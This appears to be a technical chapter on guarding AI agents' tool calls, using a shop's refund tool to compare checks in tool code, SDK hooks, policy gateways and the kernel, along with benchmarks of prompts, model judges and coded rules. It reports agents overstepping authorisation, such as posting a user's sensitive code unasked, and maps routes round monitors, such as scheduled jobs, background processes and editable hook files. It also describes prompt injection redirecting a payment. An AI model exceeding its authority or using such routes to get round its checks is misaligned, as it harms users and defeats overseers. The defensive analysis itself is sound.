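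Least privilege gives each program only the access it needs for its job. The shop's payment key might permit refunds but not transfers to new bank accounts. This limits the damage when the guard is wrong, and it leaves fewer programs to audit.

Saltzer and Schroeder offer these principles as warnings rather than absolute rules. A design that breaks one needs a closer look, but the designer may have a good reason for breaking it.

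### The confused deputy

In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy (1988) tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users could run its compiler and name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in a system directory, so the operators gave it permission to write there. The same directory held the company's billing records. One user named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output, and the compiler overwrote the records.

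The compiler had the right to write to that file, though the user did not. It acted with authority from both the user and the operators, and had no way to indicate which it was using for a given write. Hardy points out that the code was correct when its programmers wrote it and became wrong when the operators gave the compiler its extra permission.

An agent that holds the application's credentials is in much the same position as Hardy's compiler, though Hardy doesn't discuss AI agents. The shop's payment key can refund any order, while customer 881 has authority only over her own orders. If the model proposes a refund on order 5121, the payment company sees a valid request from the shop. The agent's position is arguably worse than the compiler's, because the compiler received the user's file name separately from its instructions, while a model receives instructions and outside text together.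 The ownership check in the refund guard restores the missing information about whose authority the refund relies on.

Hardy's preferred remedy was a capability, an unforgeable token that identifies an object and permits its use. The user would give the compiler a token for the output file, and a user without access to the billing file would have no token for it to give. In the shop, the harness could create a token for each of the customer's orders at login, and the refund tool would accept only tokens from that session. Order 5121 would have no token, so the model couldn't request a refund on it.

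Hardy maintains that access lists can't solve the problem, but he leaves the proof to the reader. For a single refund tool, an explicit ownership check works well enough. Handles help more when there are twenty tools and a developer forgets the check in one of them. A handle doesn't limit the refund amount, so the guard still needs its other checks.

### The check as a function

Theory treats a check as a function with four inputs:

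```
decide(principal, action, resource, history) -> allow or deny

decide(customer 881, refund 6000 cents, order 5120,
       [paid 8000, refunded 3000]) = deny
```

Anderson's panel used a table with a row for each user or program, a column for each object and the permitted operations in the cells. The table covers the first three inputs. It can permit customer 881 to receive refunds on order 5120, but it can't stop a refund that takes the total too high, because the check needs the history to do that.

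The guard doesn't have to store every past event. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) gives the example of a rule that forbids a program to send messages after reading a file. The monitor only has to record whether a read has happened. For refunds, the guard needs a running total for each order.

An approval step fits the same function, because the staff member's decision is one more event in the history.

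### Why a monitor can enforce only safety properties

Schneider asked which rules a monitor can enforce if it sees only the steps of the current run and can only stop the program before a forbidden step. He reached the answer from three limits on such a monitor:

1. It sees one run, so the rule must judge each run by itself, without comparing it with others.
2. It can't see the future. If a run has broken the rule so far, the monitor has to stop it, even if a later step would have put things right, because that step may never come. So the rule can't count on later repairs.
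3. It has to act at some definite point, so every forbidden run must become recognisably bad after finitely many steps.

A rule that meets these conditions is a safety property, informally a rule that some bad thing never happens. In symbols, with R as the set of acceptable runs:

```
if σ is not in R, then for some i, and for every continuation τ,
    σ[..i] followed by τ is not in R
```

Here σ is a run and σ[..i] is its first i steps. Every bad run has a beginning that no ending can rescue.

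Refusing one call and letting the agent try something else, as the refund guard does, doesn't enlarge the class of policies a guard can enforce. Schneider finds that monitors that notify the program instead of ending it enforce no additional policies. Several monitors in a row enforce all their rules together, so a developer can build a guard one check at a time.

The result does not depend on how the program chooses its steps. Unlike a prompt, a monitor can therefore guarantee that a safety rule holds even when the model makes mistakes or follows planted instructions, provided that the monitor sees every relevant step, can stop it and is protected from tampering by the program. But a guard that refuses every refund also satisfies every safety rule about refunds, so the theorem does not guarantee that customers get the money they are owed.

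### Monitors that hold back or add actions

In *Edit Automata* (2003), Ligatti, Bauer and Walker study monitors that can also suppress a program's actions or insert new ones. They require such a monitor to be sound (its output always obeys the rule) and transparent (it preserves the meaning of runs that already obeyed the rule).

How much a monitor gains from being able to suppress and insert actions depends on how strictly it must preserve acceptable runs. Under the strict reading, it must let each action of an acceptable run through before it considers the next. If the program may attempt any sequence of actions, even a monitor with both powers can then enforce only safety properties, because once it has altered a bad beginning, it can't pass the run through unchanged if a later action makes the whole run acceptable.

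The looser reading only requires the output to be equivalent to the original. The monitor can then hold back every action until the run so far obeys the rule, then release the held actions together. Ligatti and colleagues prove that this enforces any property of individual finite runs. In their example, a buyer takes apples and pays for them, in either order, and the monitor releases the two actions only as a pair.

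An agent usually needs the result of one tool call before it proposes the next. Ligatti and colleagues note that such interactive programs usually call for the strict reading, so the more generous theorem is less useful here than it first appears. A guard can hold back a call when the agent can continue without its result. A shop might require a notice to the old address whenever a customer changes her delivery address. The guard could hold the change until the agent proposes the notice or, more simply, send the notice itself.

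### Four rules for the shop

The rule *never refund more than the customer paid* is a safety property. The bad event is a refund that takes total refunds above the payment, and the guard can detect it from the amount paid, the earlier refunds and the proposed amount. Guard code is best suited to this kind of rule.

*Refund only genuine complaints.* This also looks like a safety property, since a refund for a false complaint is a definite bad event, but the guard can't detect that event. It can't observe whether the bowl arrived chipped or the customer dropped it, and Ligatti and colleagues list hidden outside facts among the reasons a monitor may fail. The guard can enforce a substitute, such as "refund only the amount in the assessment". If the assessor accepts a photo of somebody else's bowl, the guard will apply that rule correctly and still allow a refund for a false complaint.

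A monitor that can only stop a program cannot enforce the rule *answer every customer eventually*. An unanswered customer might always get a reply at the next step, so the run has never definitely failed. In Schneider's version, a monitor can stop a seller who has taken payment from doing anything else before providing the service, but it can't make the seller provide it.

Setting a deadline does not guarantee that the customer gets an answer. "Answer within 24 hours" is a safety property, but a monitor can't enforce it because it can't stop time from passing. A monitor can enforce "Answer within 20 tool calls" by halting the agent before call 21 if it hasn't answered, but the customer still has no answer. A monitor that can insert actions could send an acknowledgement and put the message in a staff queue, which is worth doing, but someone still has to write the answer.

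The rule *Let no customer's data influence another's reply* concerns more than one run. To know whether customer 902's data influenced the reply to customer 881, one has to compare runs in which that data differs and see whether the reply changes. Schneider places such information-flow rules outside what a monitor can enforce exactly.

A monitor can enforce a stricter rule that implies the one the shop wants. For example, the guard could block every read of another customer's data, or of anything derived from it, during customer 881's session. The agent would also need separate memory for each customer. Taken literally, this rule would stop the agent from saying that a lamp is out of stock, because customer 902 may have bought the last one. The shop probably wants a narrower rule, such as "never return another customer's name, address or order details". A guard can check the fields that a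 tool returns, but other customers' data can still influence the agent's answers in some ways, and the developers should decide which of these they accept.

### A proof needs both the rule and the path

The guard guarantees that no order is refunded more than the customer paid, provided that every refund reaches the guard, the guard applies the right rule to current data, and nothing can alter the guard or its data. If any of these conditions fails, the guarantee no longer holds.

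Even if the rule is right, the guard on `issue_refund` does not check the agent's other calls, such as ones that issue store credit or reach the payment company through a general web tool. Schneider warns of this problem with his rule against sending messages. A program may have many ways to send a message, some of them deep inside it, and the monitor's definition of "send" must include them all.

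If every refund passes through the guard but the developer forgot to count earlier refunds, complete mediation only ensures that the mistake applies to every refund. The theory takes the rule as given, so it can't be used to find this error or to decide whether "paid" includes a gift card.

An incomplete check can still be useful. If nearly all mistaken refunds go through `issue_refund`, a guard there will stop most of them. But that share has to be measured in each system, and figures from normal use may overstate how much the guard stops, because an agent that is refused may try another tool.

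Attack tests alone can't show that a check is secure. Anderson concluded that if a "tiger team" tried to break into a computer system and found nothing, the system's security was unknown. For a refund guard, it seems better to start from the payment account, list every program and person able to move money out of it, and trace each route back to see whether it goes through the check.

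## Where the check runs and which actions it sees

By tracing refunds back from the payment account, the shop's developers can find every route by which money can leave. They then have to decide where on those routes to put the guard. It can go inside the refund function, in a hook that the agent framework provides, at a gateway between the harness and its tools, or in the operating system. Its position determines which actions reach it and what information it has about them.

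### Inside the tool function

The simplest position is the first few lines of the function:

```
def issue_refund(order_id, amount_cents):
    decision = guard_refund(current_session(), order_id, amount_cents)
    if decision.outcome != "allow":
        return decision.message
    return pay_refund(order_id, amount_cents, decision.key)
```

The guard is part of the shop's own program, so it can read the order database and keep the order locked until it has recorded the refund. The team that owns the refund code maintains the guard and usually knows best what the shop's refund rules mean.

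Any other agent that uses `issue_refund` gets the guard too. But code that calls `pay_refund` directly skips it, and every new tool needs its own guard. Once a company has dozens of tools from several teams, nobody can read all the rules in one place.

The shop can also move the function and its guard into a separate refund service, which alone holds the payment key. The service then needs to know which customer each request is for. AWS's *AGENTSEC02-BP01 Implement tool authorization* lists failing to pass on the user's identity as a common mistake. This mistake makes the agent a confused deputy again.

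### In a framework hook

A hook lets developers apply one check to many tools without changing the tools' functions. After the model proposes a tool call and before the tool runs, the framework runs the developer's code and acts on the result. The team that builds the agent normally maintains the hook. Frameworks differ in which calls trigger a hook and in what happens when the hook breaks.

OpenAI's Agents SDK runs each guardrail at a particular point in the workflow. Suppose a reception agent passes a customer to a refund agent. An input guardrail on the refund agent never runs, because that agent isn't the first in the chain. An output guardrail on it runs only if it also gives the final answer, and by then the agent has issued the refund. A tool guardrail attached to `issue_refund` runs on every call to that tool, whichever agent makes it.

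According to OpenAI's *Guardrails*, input guardrails run in parallel with the agent by default. If the guardrail takes two seconds and the model generates a refund call after one, the shop can pay the customer before the run halts with an error. Setting `runInParallel` to `false` makes the guardrail finish before the model starts, which adds a delay.

A tool guardrail can run before the tool, after it or both. It can allow the call, skip it and send the model a message, or stop the whole run. Sending a message is appropriate when a customer has asked for too much, and stopping the run is appropriate when a call looks like an attack. OpenAI applies these guardrails only to function tools that the developer defines. They don't cover tools that OpenAI hosts, handoffs between agents, or the built-in tools for controlling a computer, running shell commands and applying patches. An agent wrapped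 as a tool has no direct option for attaching a tool guardrail. An agent with both a guarded refund tool and a shell could therefore contact the payment company from the shell if it can access the payment key. OpenAI's guide to human review recommends an approval step for shell commands.

Developers should test the sample code before they copy it. The sample input guardrail in *Guardrails* is meant to stop requests for maths homework, but its condition is reversed, so it stops everything except maths homework. OpenAI's human-review guide has the same example with the correct condition.

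Anthropic's *Intercept and control agent behavior with hooks* describes a different arrangement for its own Agent SDK. A refund call goes through these steps:

1. The model proposes the call, and the SDK collects the hooks that the developer has registered for `PreToolUse`, the event before a tool runs.
2. Each hook can have a matcher, a pattern that the SDK compares with the tool's name. Matchers don't test arguments, so the hook's code has to do that.
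3. The SDK runs all the matching hooks in parallel and gives each one the tool's name, its arguments and a session identifier.
4. Each hook answers allow, deny, ask or defer. Defer ends the turn so that the application can resume the call later. If the answers differ, deny wins, followed by defer, ask and allow.

The hook runs in the application's own process, so it can query the order database. But the SDK's session identifier doesn't identify customer 881, so the shop has to keep its own record of which customer each session serves. Parallel hooks finish in no fixed order, so checks that depend on one another, such as ownership before balance, belong in a single hook. A hook can also return immediately and continue in the background, but it can't then block the action, so this suits only logging and notifications.

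Hooks in Claude Code's settings files also run when a subagent calls a tool, so an agent can't avoid them by delegating. They also cover MCP tools, which have names such as `mcp__shop__issue_refund`. The matcher `mcp__shop__.*` matches every tool on that server. The matcher `mcp__shop` matches none, so a refund check that used it would never run.

Anthropic's two forms of hook handle failure differently. In the Agent SDK, a `PreToolUse` hook that exceeds its time limit blocks the call. In Claude Code, a hook can be a separate script, and if that script crashes, times out or has a mistyped path, Claude Code by default lets the call continue to the ordinary permission rules. The script can block the call by exiting with code 2, but code 1, which Unix programs conventionally use to report failure, normally doesn't block it. Setting `"onFailure": "block"` makes a script hook block the call when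 the hook fails. Anthropic suggests testing this by leaving the script missing and confirming that Claude Code refuses a harmless command.

An administrator can place hooks in managed settings, and users can't switch those hooks off from their own settings. This also helps protect the hooks from tampering. Claude Code normally picks up edits to hooks in settings files automatically, so a policy hook shouldn't be in a file the agent can write to.

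Some products replace the code with a form. In UiPath's *Custom guardrails*, a developer picks a tool, sets conditions on its input or output fields and chooses whether to log the call, remove fields, block the tool or send the case to a person. Such a rule can send refunds above $40 to staff, but it can't look up who bought the order, because its conditions test only the tool's own fields.

### At a gateway with a policy engine

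With a gateway, the harness sends tool calls to a separate server, which decides on each one before forwarding it. A platform or security team usually runs this server for many agents. In Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, AgentCore Gateway is the enforcement point, and a component called Policy is the policy engine. A $5 refund on order 5120 passes through them as follows:

1. The shop's login service gives customer 881 a signed token. The harness sends the tool call to the gateway with this token.
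2. The gateway verifies the token. The customer becomes the principal, with an identifier and tags, such as a role, from the token.
3. The gateway describes the call to the policy engine. The action is the tool's name, the resource is the gateway, and the context contains the tool's arguments.
4. The engine compares the request with every rule. If any `forbid` rule matches, it refuses the call. Otherwise it allows the call if at least one `permit` rule matches, and refuses it if none does.
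5. If the answer is yes, the gateway calls the refund tool with credentials that it holds for that tool. AWS's monitoring service logs the decision either way.

This Cedar rule limits each refund to between one cent and $100:

```
permit(
  principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"RefundTool___issue_refund",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"<gateway identifier>"
)
when {
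  context.input.amount_cents >= 1 &&
  context.input.amount_cents <= 10000
};
```

The part in round brackets limits the rule to requests in which a user with a token calls the refund tool through this gateway. The `when` part tests the arguments. In an emergency, an operator can stop refunds from every agent that uses the gateway by adding a `forbid` rule for the same action. AWS's *Common policy patterns* includes that rule and one that stops every tool on the gateway.

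The action's name has three underscores between the target and the tool. AWS uses only two in its introductory example, so a developer who copies it may get the name wrong. A name that matches nothing causes refusals in a `permit` rule, which somebody will notice, but in a `forbid` rule it would fail to block the tool. AgentCore should catch the mistake, because each policy has to fit a schema that AWS generates from the gateway's list of tools.

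Developers can first run a policy in `LOG_ONLY` mode, which records its decisions on live traffic without enforcing them. Developers can then see which legitimate refunds a rule would refuse. Afterwards, they must remember to switch to enforcement.

A gateway can also hide tools from an agent. AWS lists a tool for a caller if the policy would permit at least one possible call to it, so customer 881's agent receives `issue_refund` even though the gateway would refuse a $500 refund. agentgateway, an open-source alternative, also removes forbidden tools from the list, but its tool rules apply only to MCP traffic.

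As the ownership check showed, an AgentCore rule can't look up an order's buyer. This is because, according to AWS's *Schema constraints*, the only context available to an ordinary access rule is the tool's input, and policy writers can't define new kinds of entity, such as an order. *Implement tool authorization* appears to conflict with this, because it says that conditions can also use the time of day. A developer who needs a time-based rule should therefore test it first.

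The token can carry some facts. One of AWS's examples lets clinicians reschedule appointments only for patients in their own care. A token could work for facts that rarely change, but a refund balance in it would be out of date after the first refund. The gateway can also run an interceptor, the developer's own code, before it calls the tool. AWS recommends interceptors for custom logic, and one could look up the order. But the gateway team would then have to maintain a connection to the order database, and the rule would again be ordinary program code.

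### Central rules or rules beside the tool

AWS makes a reasonable case for central rules. A security team can review one policy for every agent and read one log of decisions. The rules are outside the agent's code, so a mistake in that code can't remove them. AWS chose Cedar because people can read it and software can analyse it. According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, the analysis detects rules that are too permissive or too restrictive and conditions that can never be true. It presumably can't detect a valid rule that differs from what the developer intended, such as 30 days from purchase when the shop meant 30 days from delivery.

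AWS goes further and claims that central policy removes the need for custom security code. That seems wrong for the refund tool, which needs facts from the order database. The claim also applies only to traffic that goes through the gateway.

A check beside the tool has access to those facts and can keep the order locked throughout the refund. An interceptor at the gateway finishes before the refund function runs, so a colleague could refund the same lamp by phone between the check and the refund.

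The shop could sensibly put access to tools, fixed limits and the emergency stop at the gateway, and keep checks on ownership, balances and duplicate payments in the refund service. The $100 limit might then exist in both places. If one team raises its copy to $150 and the other doesn't, the lower limit still applies, because a call has to pass both checks. A $120 refund would fail, and staff may have trouble working out why.

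### In the operating system

A program can open a file, start another program or connect to a network only by sending a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system. On Linux, administrators can use a technology called eBPF to attach small programs that record these requests or, in some cases, block them. The people who run the machines usually maintain these controls.

This position covers actions that never were tool calls. If an agent writes a script and runs it, the script's network connections still go through the kernel. But the kernel has little information about what an action means. Here is roughly what a check could read about the same $5 refund in each position:

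```
tool function:  customer 881, order 5120, paid 8000, refunded 3000,
                assessed 500, amount_cents 500
hook:           issue_refund, order_id 5120, amount_cents 500, session 17
gateway:        user 881, issue_refund, order_id 5120, amount_cents 500
kernel:         process 2214 connects to 203.0.113.7, port 443
```

A $500 refund to the wrong customer would produce the same last line. A kernel control also receives events from every other program on the machine.

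### How guardscope measured coverage

*guardscope* is an attempt to measure what controls in these positions actually check. Toyoda and colleagues began by listing 15 paths by which an agent's action can take effect. They then defined eight designs:

- no control
- a gateway for tool servers reached over HTTP, the ordinary web protocol
- the same gateway, with a block on network traffic that goes around it
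- that arrangement, with tool servers on the same machine also behind the gateway
- the harness's own permission settings
- those settings plus a gateway
- a policy engine inside the harness
- a control in the kernel

A check inside the tool function is not among them.

For each design, they worked out whether an action on each path would pass the control. The table gives their answers for four positions. "Depends" means the result varies with how developers connect the parts. The three designs with a check in the harness share a column because their answers are identical.

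| Path | Gateway, HTTP only | Gateway for all tool servers, other traffic blocked | Check in the harness | Kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool call to a server over HTTP | checked | checked | checked | checked |
| Tool call to a local server through pipes | missed | checked | checked | checked |
| Tool call to a local server by another local channel | missed | checked | checked | checked |
| Tool that changes only the harness's memory | missed | missed | checked | missed |
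| Subprocess, such as a shell command | missed | missed | checked | checked |
| Direct network connection | missed | blocked | missed | checked |
| Tool that itself calls a tool server | depends | depends | missed | checked |
| Delegation to another agent | depends | depends | depends | checked |
| Effect of the model's text without a tool call | missed | depends | missed | checked |
| Protocol request other than a tool call | depends | depends | missed | checked |
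| File or network operation by the harness's own process | missed | missed | missed | checked |
| Request to a helper program on the same machine | missed | missed | missed | checked |
| Job handed to a scheduler | missed | missed | missed | depends |
| Background process that outlives its tool call | missed | missed | missed | checked |
| Request from a tool server back to the harness | missed | missed | missed | checked |

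Every design outside the kernel misses the last five paths. For example, an agent can schedule a script to run at midnight. The harness isn't involved when the script runs, so its hooks have nothing to check. A check in the kernel fully covers 13 paths, far more than a check in any other position.

To test the analysis, Toyoda and colleagues ran the same 15 actions in each design. These actions cover only four of the 15 paths: tool calls over HTTP, tool calls through pipes, direct operations by the harness's process and direct network connections. A script replaced the language model and sent the actions to a real harness, mostly one called Pi. Before each run, the test software tried an action that the policy prohibited, and started measuring only after the control had refused and logged it.

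*guardscope* compared the control's log with kernel records from a separate eBPF sensor. An action that took effect without a decision in the log had bypassed the control. If the log contained a refusal, the kernel record had to show that the action hadn't happened.

The results matched the analysis for the kinds of action tested. The HTTP gateway, Microsoft's agent governance toolkit, made decisions only on HTTP tool calls. Blocking other network traffic stopped the two direct connections, and routing local tool servers through the gateway let it check tool calls made through pipes. The harness's controls checked both kinds of tool call, which made up seven of the fifteen actions. The other eight, including file writes, process starts and access to credentials, took effect without any check. Combining a gateway with the harness's permission settings still left eight actions unchecked.

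The kernel control, a research system called ActPlane, checked seven actions, allowing six and killing one process as it started. It missed all seven tool calls, because it had no eBPF program attached at the points they passed through, and one network message, because of a known gap. So a control in the kernel can in principle cover 13 of 15 paths, but a particular product there may check fewer than half the actions in a test. ActPlane also failed to load on two of the Linux kernel versions that Toyoda and colleagues tried, which suggests that maintaining it would take some work.

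### How far the findings reach

The workload exercised only one of the five paths that every design outside the kernel misses, direct operations by the harness's own process. The evidence for the other four is analysis, which is plausible for scheduled jobs and background processes, but nobody has yet measured those paths by running a workload.

Even the path that Toyoda and colleagues tested is less clear than the table suggests. They give Claude Code's tools for reading, writing and editing files as examples of it, but Anthropic documents a hook that reads the file path from a write request and blocks the request before Claude Code creates the file. A check in the harness therefore covers that action, which makes the example a poor one. The path does exist, because the check would still miss file operations that a tool carries out but that don't appear in its arguments.

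The treatment of subprocesses is also confusing. According to the analysis, checks in the harness cover them, but the processes started during the test went unchecked. Toyoda and colleagues don't count these as a test of the subprocess path, presumably because the workload started them without a tool call. The table therefore doesn't show that a hook will catch every new process.

The researchers developed the list of paths in discussion with two AI models and offer no proof that it is complete, so there may be others. The fixed workload can't show how often a real agent uses each path. A coding agent constantly starts processes, for example, while an agent that only answers customers and issues refunds may never start one.

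According to Toyoda and colleagues' table, a gateway arrangement that blocks direct network connections and a check in the harness that covers subprocesses would together handle more than either does alone. Their conclusion that combining designs outside the kernel adds information but not coverage is therefore too broad, though it is true of the five paths and the combination they ran.

Their stronger suggestion is to combine a check in the harness with a control in the kernel. In the test, the harness controls checked the seven tool calls, and ActPlane checked seven of the other eight actions. Together they would have covered 14 of the 15, though Toyoda and colleagues didn't run that combination. ActPlane's check would be more limited, because it could apply rules only about programs, files and network addresses, while the harness could apply a rule about an order number.

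Most products available to companies today have the narrower coverage. Gateways are the largest group in Toyoda and colleagues' survey, which relies mainly on documentation, and most are listed there without a way to block traffic that bypasses them.

For refunds, the shop can avoid much of this problem by putting the check in the refund service rather than in the agent. If only that service holds the payment key, and the network lets only that service contact the payment company, scheduled jobs and background scripts also have to go through it to issue a refund. The service can then check the customer, the order and the balance for every refund request. This works only if the agent can't edit the order records.

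## Benchmark experiments on instructions, model judges and coded rules

Developers can apply a rule such as "refund only orders that belong to the customer" to an AI agent in three ways. They can write the rule into the agent's prompt and rely on the agent to follow it. They can give the rule and the agent's proposed refund to a second model, called a model judge, which decides whether to allow it. Or they can write code that looks up the order and checks that the customer is the buyer.

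Comparing instructions, model judges and coded rules requires measuring both the share of forbidden calls that each one stops and the share of legitimate work that it blocks. Few experiments apply the same rule in all three ways, so most comparisons rely on separate tests with different tasks and models.

### Telling the agent

In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents exceed a user's request when only the instruction limits them. They collected 44 real cases from news reports, forums, research and other published material, and expanded them into 286 tasks in ten areas, including office work, travel and finance. Each task lists in advance the actions that would go beyond what the user authorised. In one case, the user asks an agent to find out why a program won't compile and lets it consult a forum. The agent reports the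 correct fix, but first it posts a reply containing sensitive code under the user's account, which the user never authorised it to do.

The test environment deliberately has no access controls on these actions. An agent can complete every task without overstepping, and it can ask a simulated user, who rejects any proposal that goes too far. The October 2026 paper covers four models at two levels of reasoning effort in three harnesses, with 6,864 runs across the 24 combinations. Two of the models were GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM 5.3. The others were Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026), a blog post about the paper.

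Agents overstepped in 19.2 per cent of runs. The rate ranged from 10.5 per cent for the best combination of model, harness and reasoning effort to 26.6 per cent for the worst. Both used the same harness and high reasoning effort, so the difference came from the model. More reasoning made almost no difference overall (19.1 per cent at high effort, 19.3 at low). Agents also overstepped more often under ordinary pressures (23.5 per cent) than under planted malicious instructions (17.6 per cent), so a filter that detects only prompt injection would miss much of the problem.

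SmarterArticles reports no correlation between task completion and overstepping across the 24 combinations, so careful agents don't seem to have completed fewer tasks.

Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0 per cent of runs, compared with 21.6 per cent for those that didn't. The experiment didn't force any agent to ask, so the difference may arise because cautious models both ask more and overstep less.

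The 19.2 per cent figure is also a poor guide to how often agents break a ban stated in the prompt. In the forum case, the user didn't mention posting, so the agent had to infer that it shouldn't post.

In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how agents behave when the prompt states what the user consents to. In May 2026 they gave coding agents harmless jobs, such as tidying a folder that holds some rubbish and the only copy of a file of live passwords. Each job had two versions, which differed only in whether they included a paragraph stating what the user consented to. Claude Code overstepped in 0.0 per cent of the jobs with the paragraph and 17.1 per cent of those without it. The reported significance test implies that the 17.1 per cent represents 13 jobs out of 76.

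A clearly stated limit worked very well here, although no failures in 76 runs is still compatible with a true failure rate of about 4 per cent. Qu and colleagues treat the result as a flaw in benchmarks, because an agent can match its actions against the paragraph without working out the limits. Developers should still state the limits, since it matters little to them why the agent stays within bounds. However, the jobs were harmless, nobody tried to talk the agent out of its instructions, and somebody had to think of each limit beforehand.

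The full benchmark has 500 scenarios and about 7,500 runs across four coding products and six models. Removing the paragraph raised the rate of overstepping by 12 to 17 percentage points on every model the products shared. The choice of product had an even larger effect. OpenHands, which asks before it continues, overstepped in 0.2 to 4.5 per cent of runs depending on the model, while the other three products, which are more permissive, did so in 5.4 to 27.7 per cent. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rate ranged from 1.1 to 27.7 per cent across products. A prompt that stops an agent from overstepping in one product may therefore fail in another with the same model.

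*SNARE* (2026) searches automatically for harmless coding tasks that trigger this behaviour, and found it in 19.51 per cent of tasks across 20 agent-model pairs. The result is close to 19.2 per cent, probably by coincidence. Researchers picked the situations in both benchmarks because agents tend to overstep in them, so a shop can't infer that one in five of its refunds will go wrong.

### Asking another model to judge the call

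A judge checks the call before it runs, so it can stop an action that the agent's instructions failed to prevent. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) tests whether judges stop the right actions. Its scenarios keep the operation fixed and change only the permission. A refund, for instance, is allowed while a delegation is active and forbidden after someone revokes it. Each of the 50 scenarios has two allowed and two forbidden versions, so a judge that always allows or always blocks gets half of them wrong. Three security specialists labelled the 200 versions and all agreed on 186.

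The judge receives the policy, the request and the evidence, and the software runs the operation only if the judge allows it. Two of the eight setups made no mistakes on the 160 versions reserved for testing, half of which were forbidden. They were Qwen3.5-27B, a general model, and GPT-OSS Safeguard, an OpenAI model for applying a custom policy. Nemotron, from NVIDIA, allowed 58 of the 80 forbidden operations. Qwen3Guard allowed 72, and it couldn't have done much better, because it checks text against fixed categories of harmful content and a forbidden refund fits none of them.

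The other, harder test set contains 1,215 requests from public examples for two policy engines, OpenFGA and Cedar. The engines supply the correct answers, so a coded rule scores 100 per cent by definition, and the test measures how closely a model can reproduce those answers.

| Judge | Forbidden requests stopped (of 448) | Lawful requests blocked (of 767) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 447 (99.8%) | 10 (1.3%) |
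| GPT-OSS Safeguard | 436 (97.3%) | 179 (23.3%) |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 187 (41.7%) | 111 (14.5%) |

Qwen3.5-27B gave only one wrong approval, which let a user, Bob, view a folder because he owned a document inside it. Safeguard wrongly refused another user, Diana, access to an expense she had submitted. The policy counts submitters as editors and lets editors view expenses, but Safeguard missed this chain of rules. A policy engine follows such chains exactly, so a developer who already has the rule in a policy engine has little reason to ask a model.

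In a further experiment, the judges had to return a structured report with the policy's requirements, their findings and the evidence. In each of three repeated runs, the software couldn't read a decision in 117 to 124 of Qwen3.5-9B's 160 answers, or in 48 to 50 of Qwen3.5-27B's. The software fails closed, so it blocked the operation each time, and some apparent refusals were therefore unreadable answers rather than judgements.

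In an earlier run with the smaller model, none of the 80 forbidden operations went through, but the judge had refused only 22 of them. The other 58 stopped because the judge's answers were unreadable. Only 10 of the 80 lawful operations ran. When Jing and colleagues forced the output into a fixed JSON format, 71 lawful operations ran and the forbidden ones were all still blocked. A vendor's claim that its judge blocked every violation therefore means little without the number of lawful requests that got through.

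Model judges can also give different answers to the same input. Jing and colleagues put the same 160 inputs to Qwen3.5-9B three times as a plain question, with some randomness in the output. In the three runs, it allowed 3, 0 and 14 forbidden operations, and 57, 41 and 71 lawful ones. A coded ownership check always gives the same answer for the same order.

A developer might add a second judge and require both to approve a request. Whether this helps depends heavily on the first judge. Adding Qwen3.5-27B to the weak Qwen3.5-9B removed 260 of the 9B model's 261 wrong approvals but blocked 8 more lawful requests. Adding Safeguard to Qwen3.5-27B removed the 27B model's only wrong approval but blocked 171 more lawful requests.

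All these judges received the relevant evidence along with the request. In the shop example, code would still have to look up who bought order 5120, and one more line could then compare the two customer numbers. A model judge makes more sense when the evidence needs interpretation, for example to decide whether a colleague's message really delegates authority to approve refunds.

### Letting fixed rules decide

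Later work on coded rules refers to two designs from 2025. Progent, by Shi and colleagues, is designed to give an agent only the privileges it needs. Its rules check tool names and arguments, and a logical constraint solver determines whether each change to the rules widens or narrows the set of permitted calls. AgentSpec, by Wang, Poskitt and Sun, lets developers customise rules, which it enforces while the agent is running.

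As the forged letter in the refund example showed, a guard may need to know where an argument's value came from. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *ActGov*, use a model to work this out and leave the decision to fixed rules. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay a bill, and a planted email supplies a different account:

1. The agent proposes a payment to the planted account, and ActGov holds the call.
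2. Ordinary code records the features it can read directly. The tool sends money out, the user's task permits payments, and no approval is outstanding.
3. An isolated model fills in the few features that require reading text. It has to pick each answer from a fixed list. Here it labels the account as a payee and its source as untrusted injected content. Other possible sources include the user's own request and a trusted document.
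4. Code combines these features, for instance to determine whether that source is acceptable for a payee.
5. Fixed rules give the decision. Some limit the task to certain tools, some are absolute bans, and some require approval when the evidence is weak. A ban on untrusted targets stops this payment.

The rules determine whether the payment is allowed, using features supplied by the model. The same features always produce the same decision, but if the model wrongly labels the planted account as coming from the user, the rules will use that label.

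Before deployment, a solver called Z3 searches for a case in which the rules break a stated safety requirement:

```
exists r, v such that
    r is a possible set of features,
    the rules give decision v for r, and
    v breaks a safety requirement
```

If the solver finds no such case, this proves that the rules meet the requirement for every combination of features. The proof is useful when there are dozens of rules, but it doesn't cover the model's labels in step 3 or unwritten requirements.

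Zhang, Peng and colleagues tested ActGov on two prompt-injection benchmarks. AgentDojo simulates workplaces, banking, travel and Slack. AgentDyn has longer tasks in which the agent must follow some instructions from outside sources and ignore others. GPT-5.5 drafted the rules over ten rounds, using half of the pairs of task and attack, and people reviewed them. The other half served as the test. These are the results with DeepSeek-v4-pro as the agent:

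| Benchmark | Defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | none | 87.8% | 6.1% |
| AgentDojo | ActGov | 75.5% | 0.0% |
| AgentDojo | Progent | 81.6% | 0.8% |
| AgentDyn | none | 76.7% | 8.6% |
| AgentDyn | ActGov | 60.0% | 0.7% |
| AgentDyn | Progent | 21.7% | 1.4% |

On AgentDyn, the percentages correspond to 24 successful attacks out of 280 without a defence and 2 with ActGov, a reduction of about 90%. The agent completed 46 of 60 ordinary tasks without ActGov and 36 with it. With the other three models, ActGov lowered the task completion rate by 0 to 3 percentage points on AgentDyn and by 4 to 14 on AgentDojo.

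Zhang, Peng and colleagues describe this as preserving utility, which seems generous when more than a fifth of the completed tasks are lost. ActGov is also not clearly better than Progent on AgentDojo, where Progent kept more of DeepSeek's tasks but let a few attacks through. ActGov's lead on AgentDyn is very large. However, the ActGov researchers ran Progent themselves and had less reason to tune it than their own system.

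### One policy in three forms

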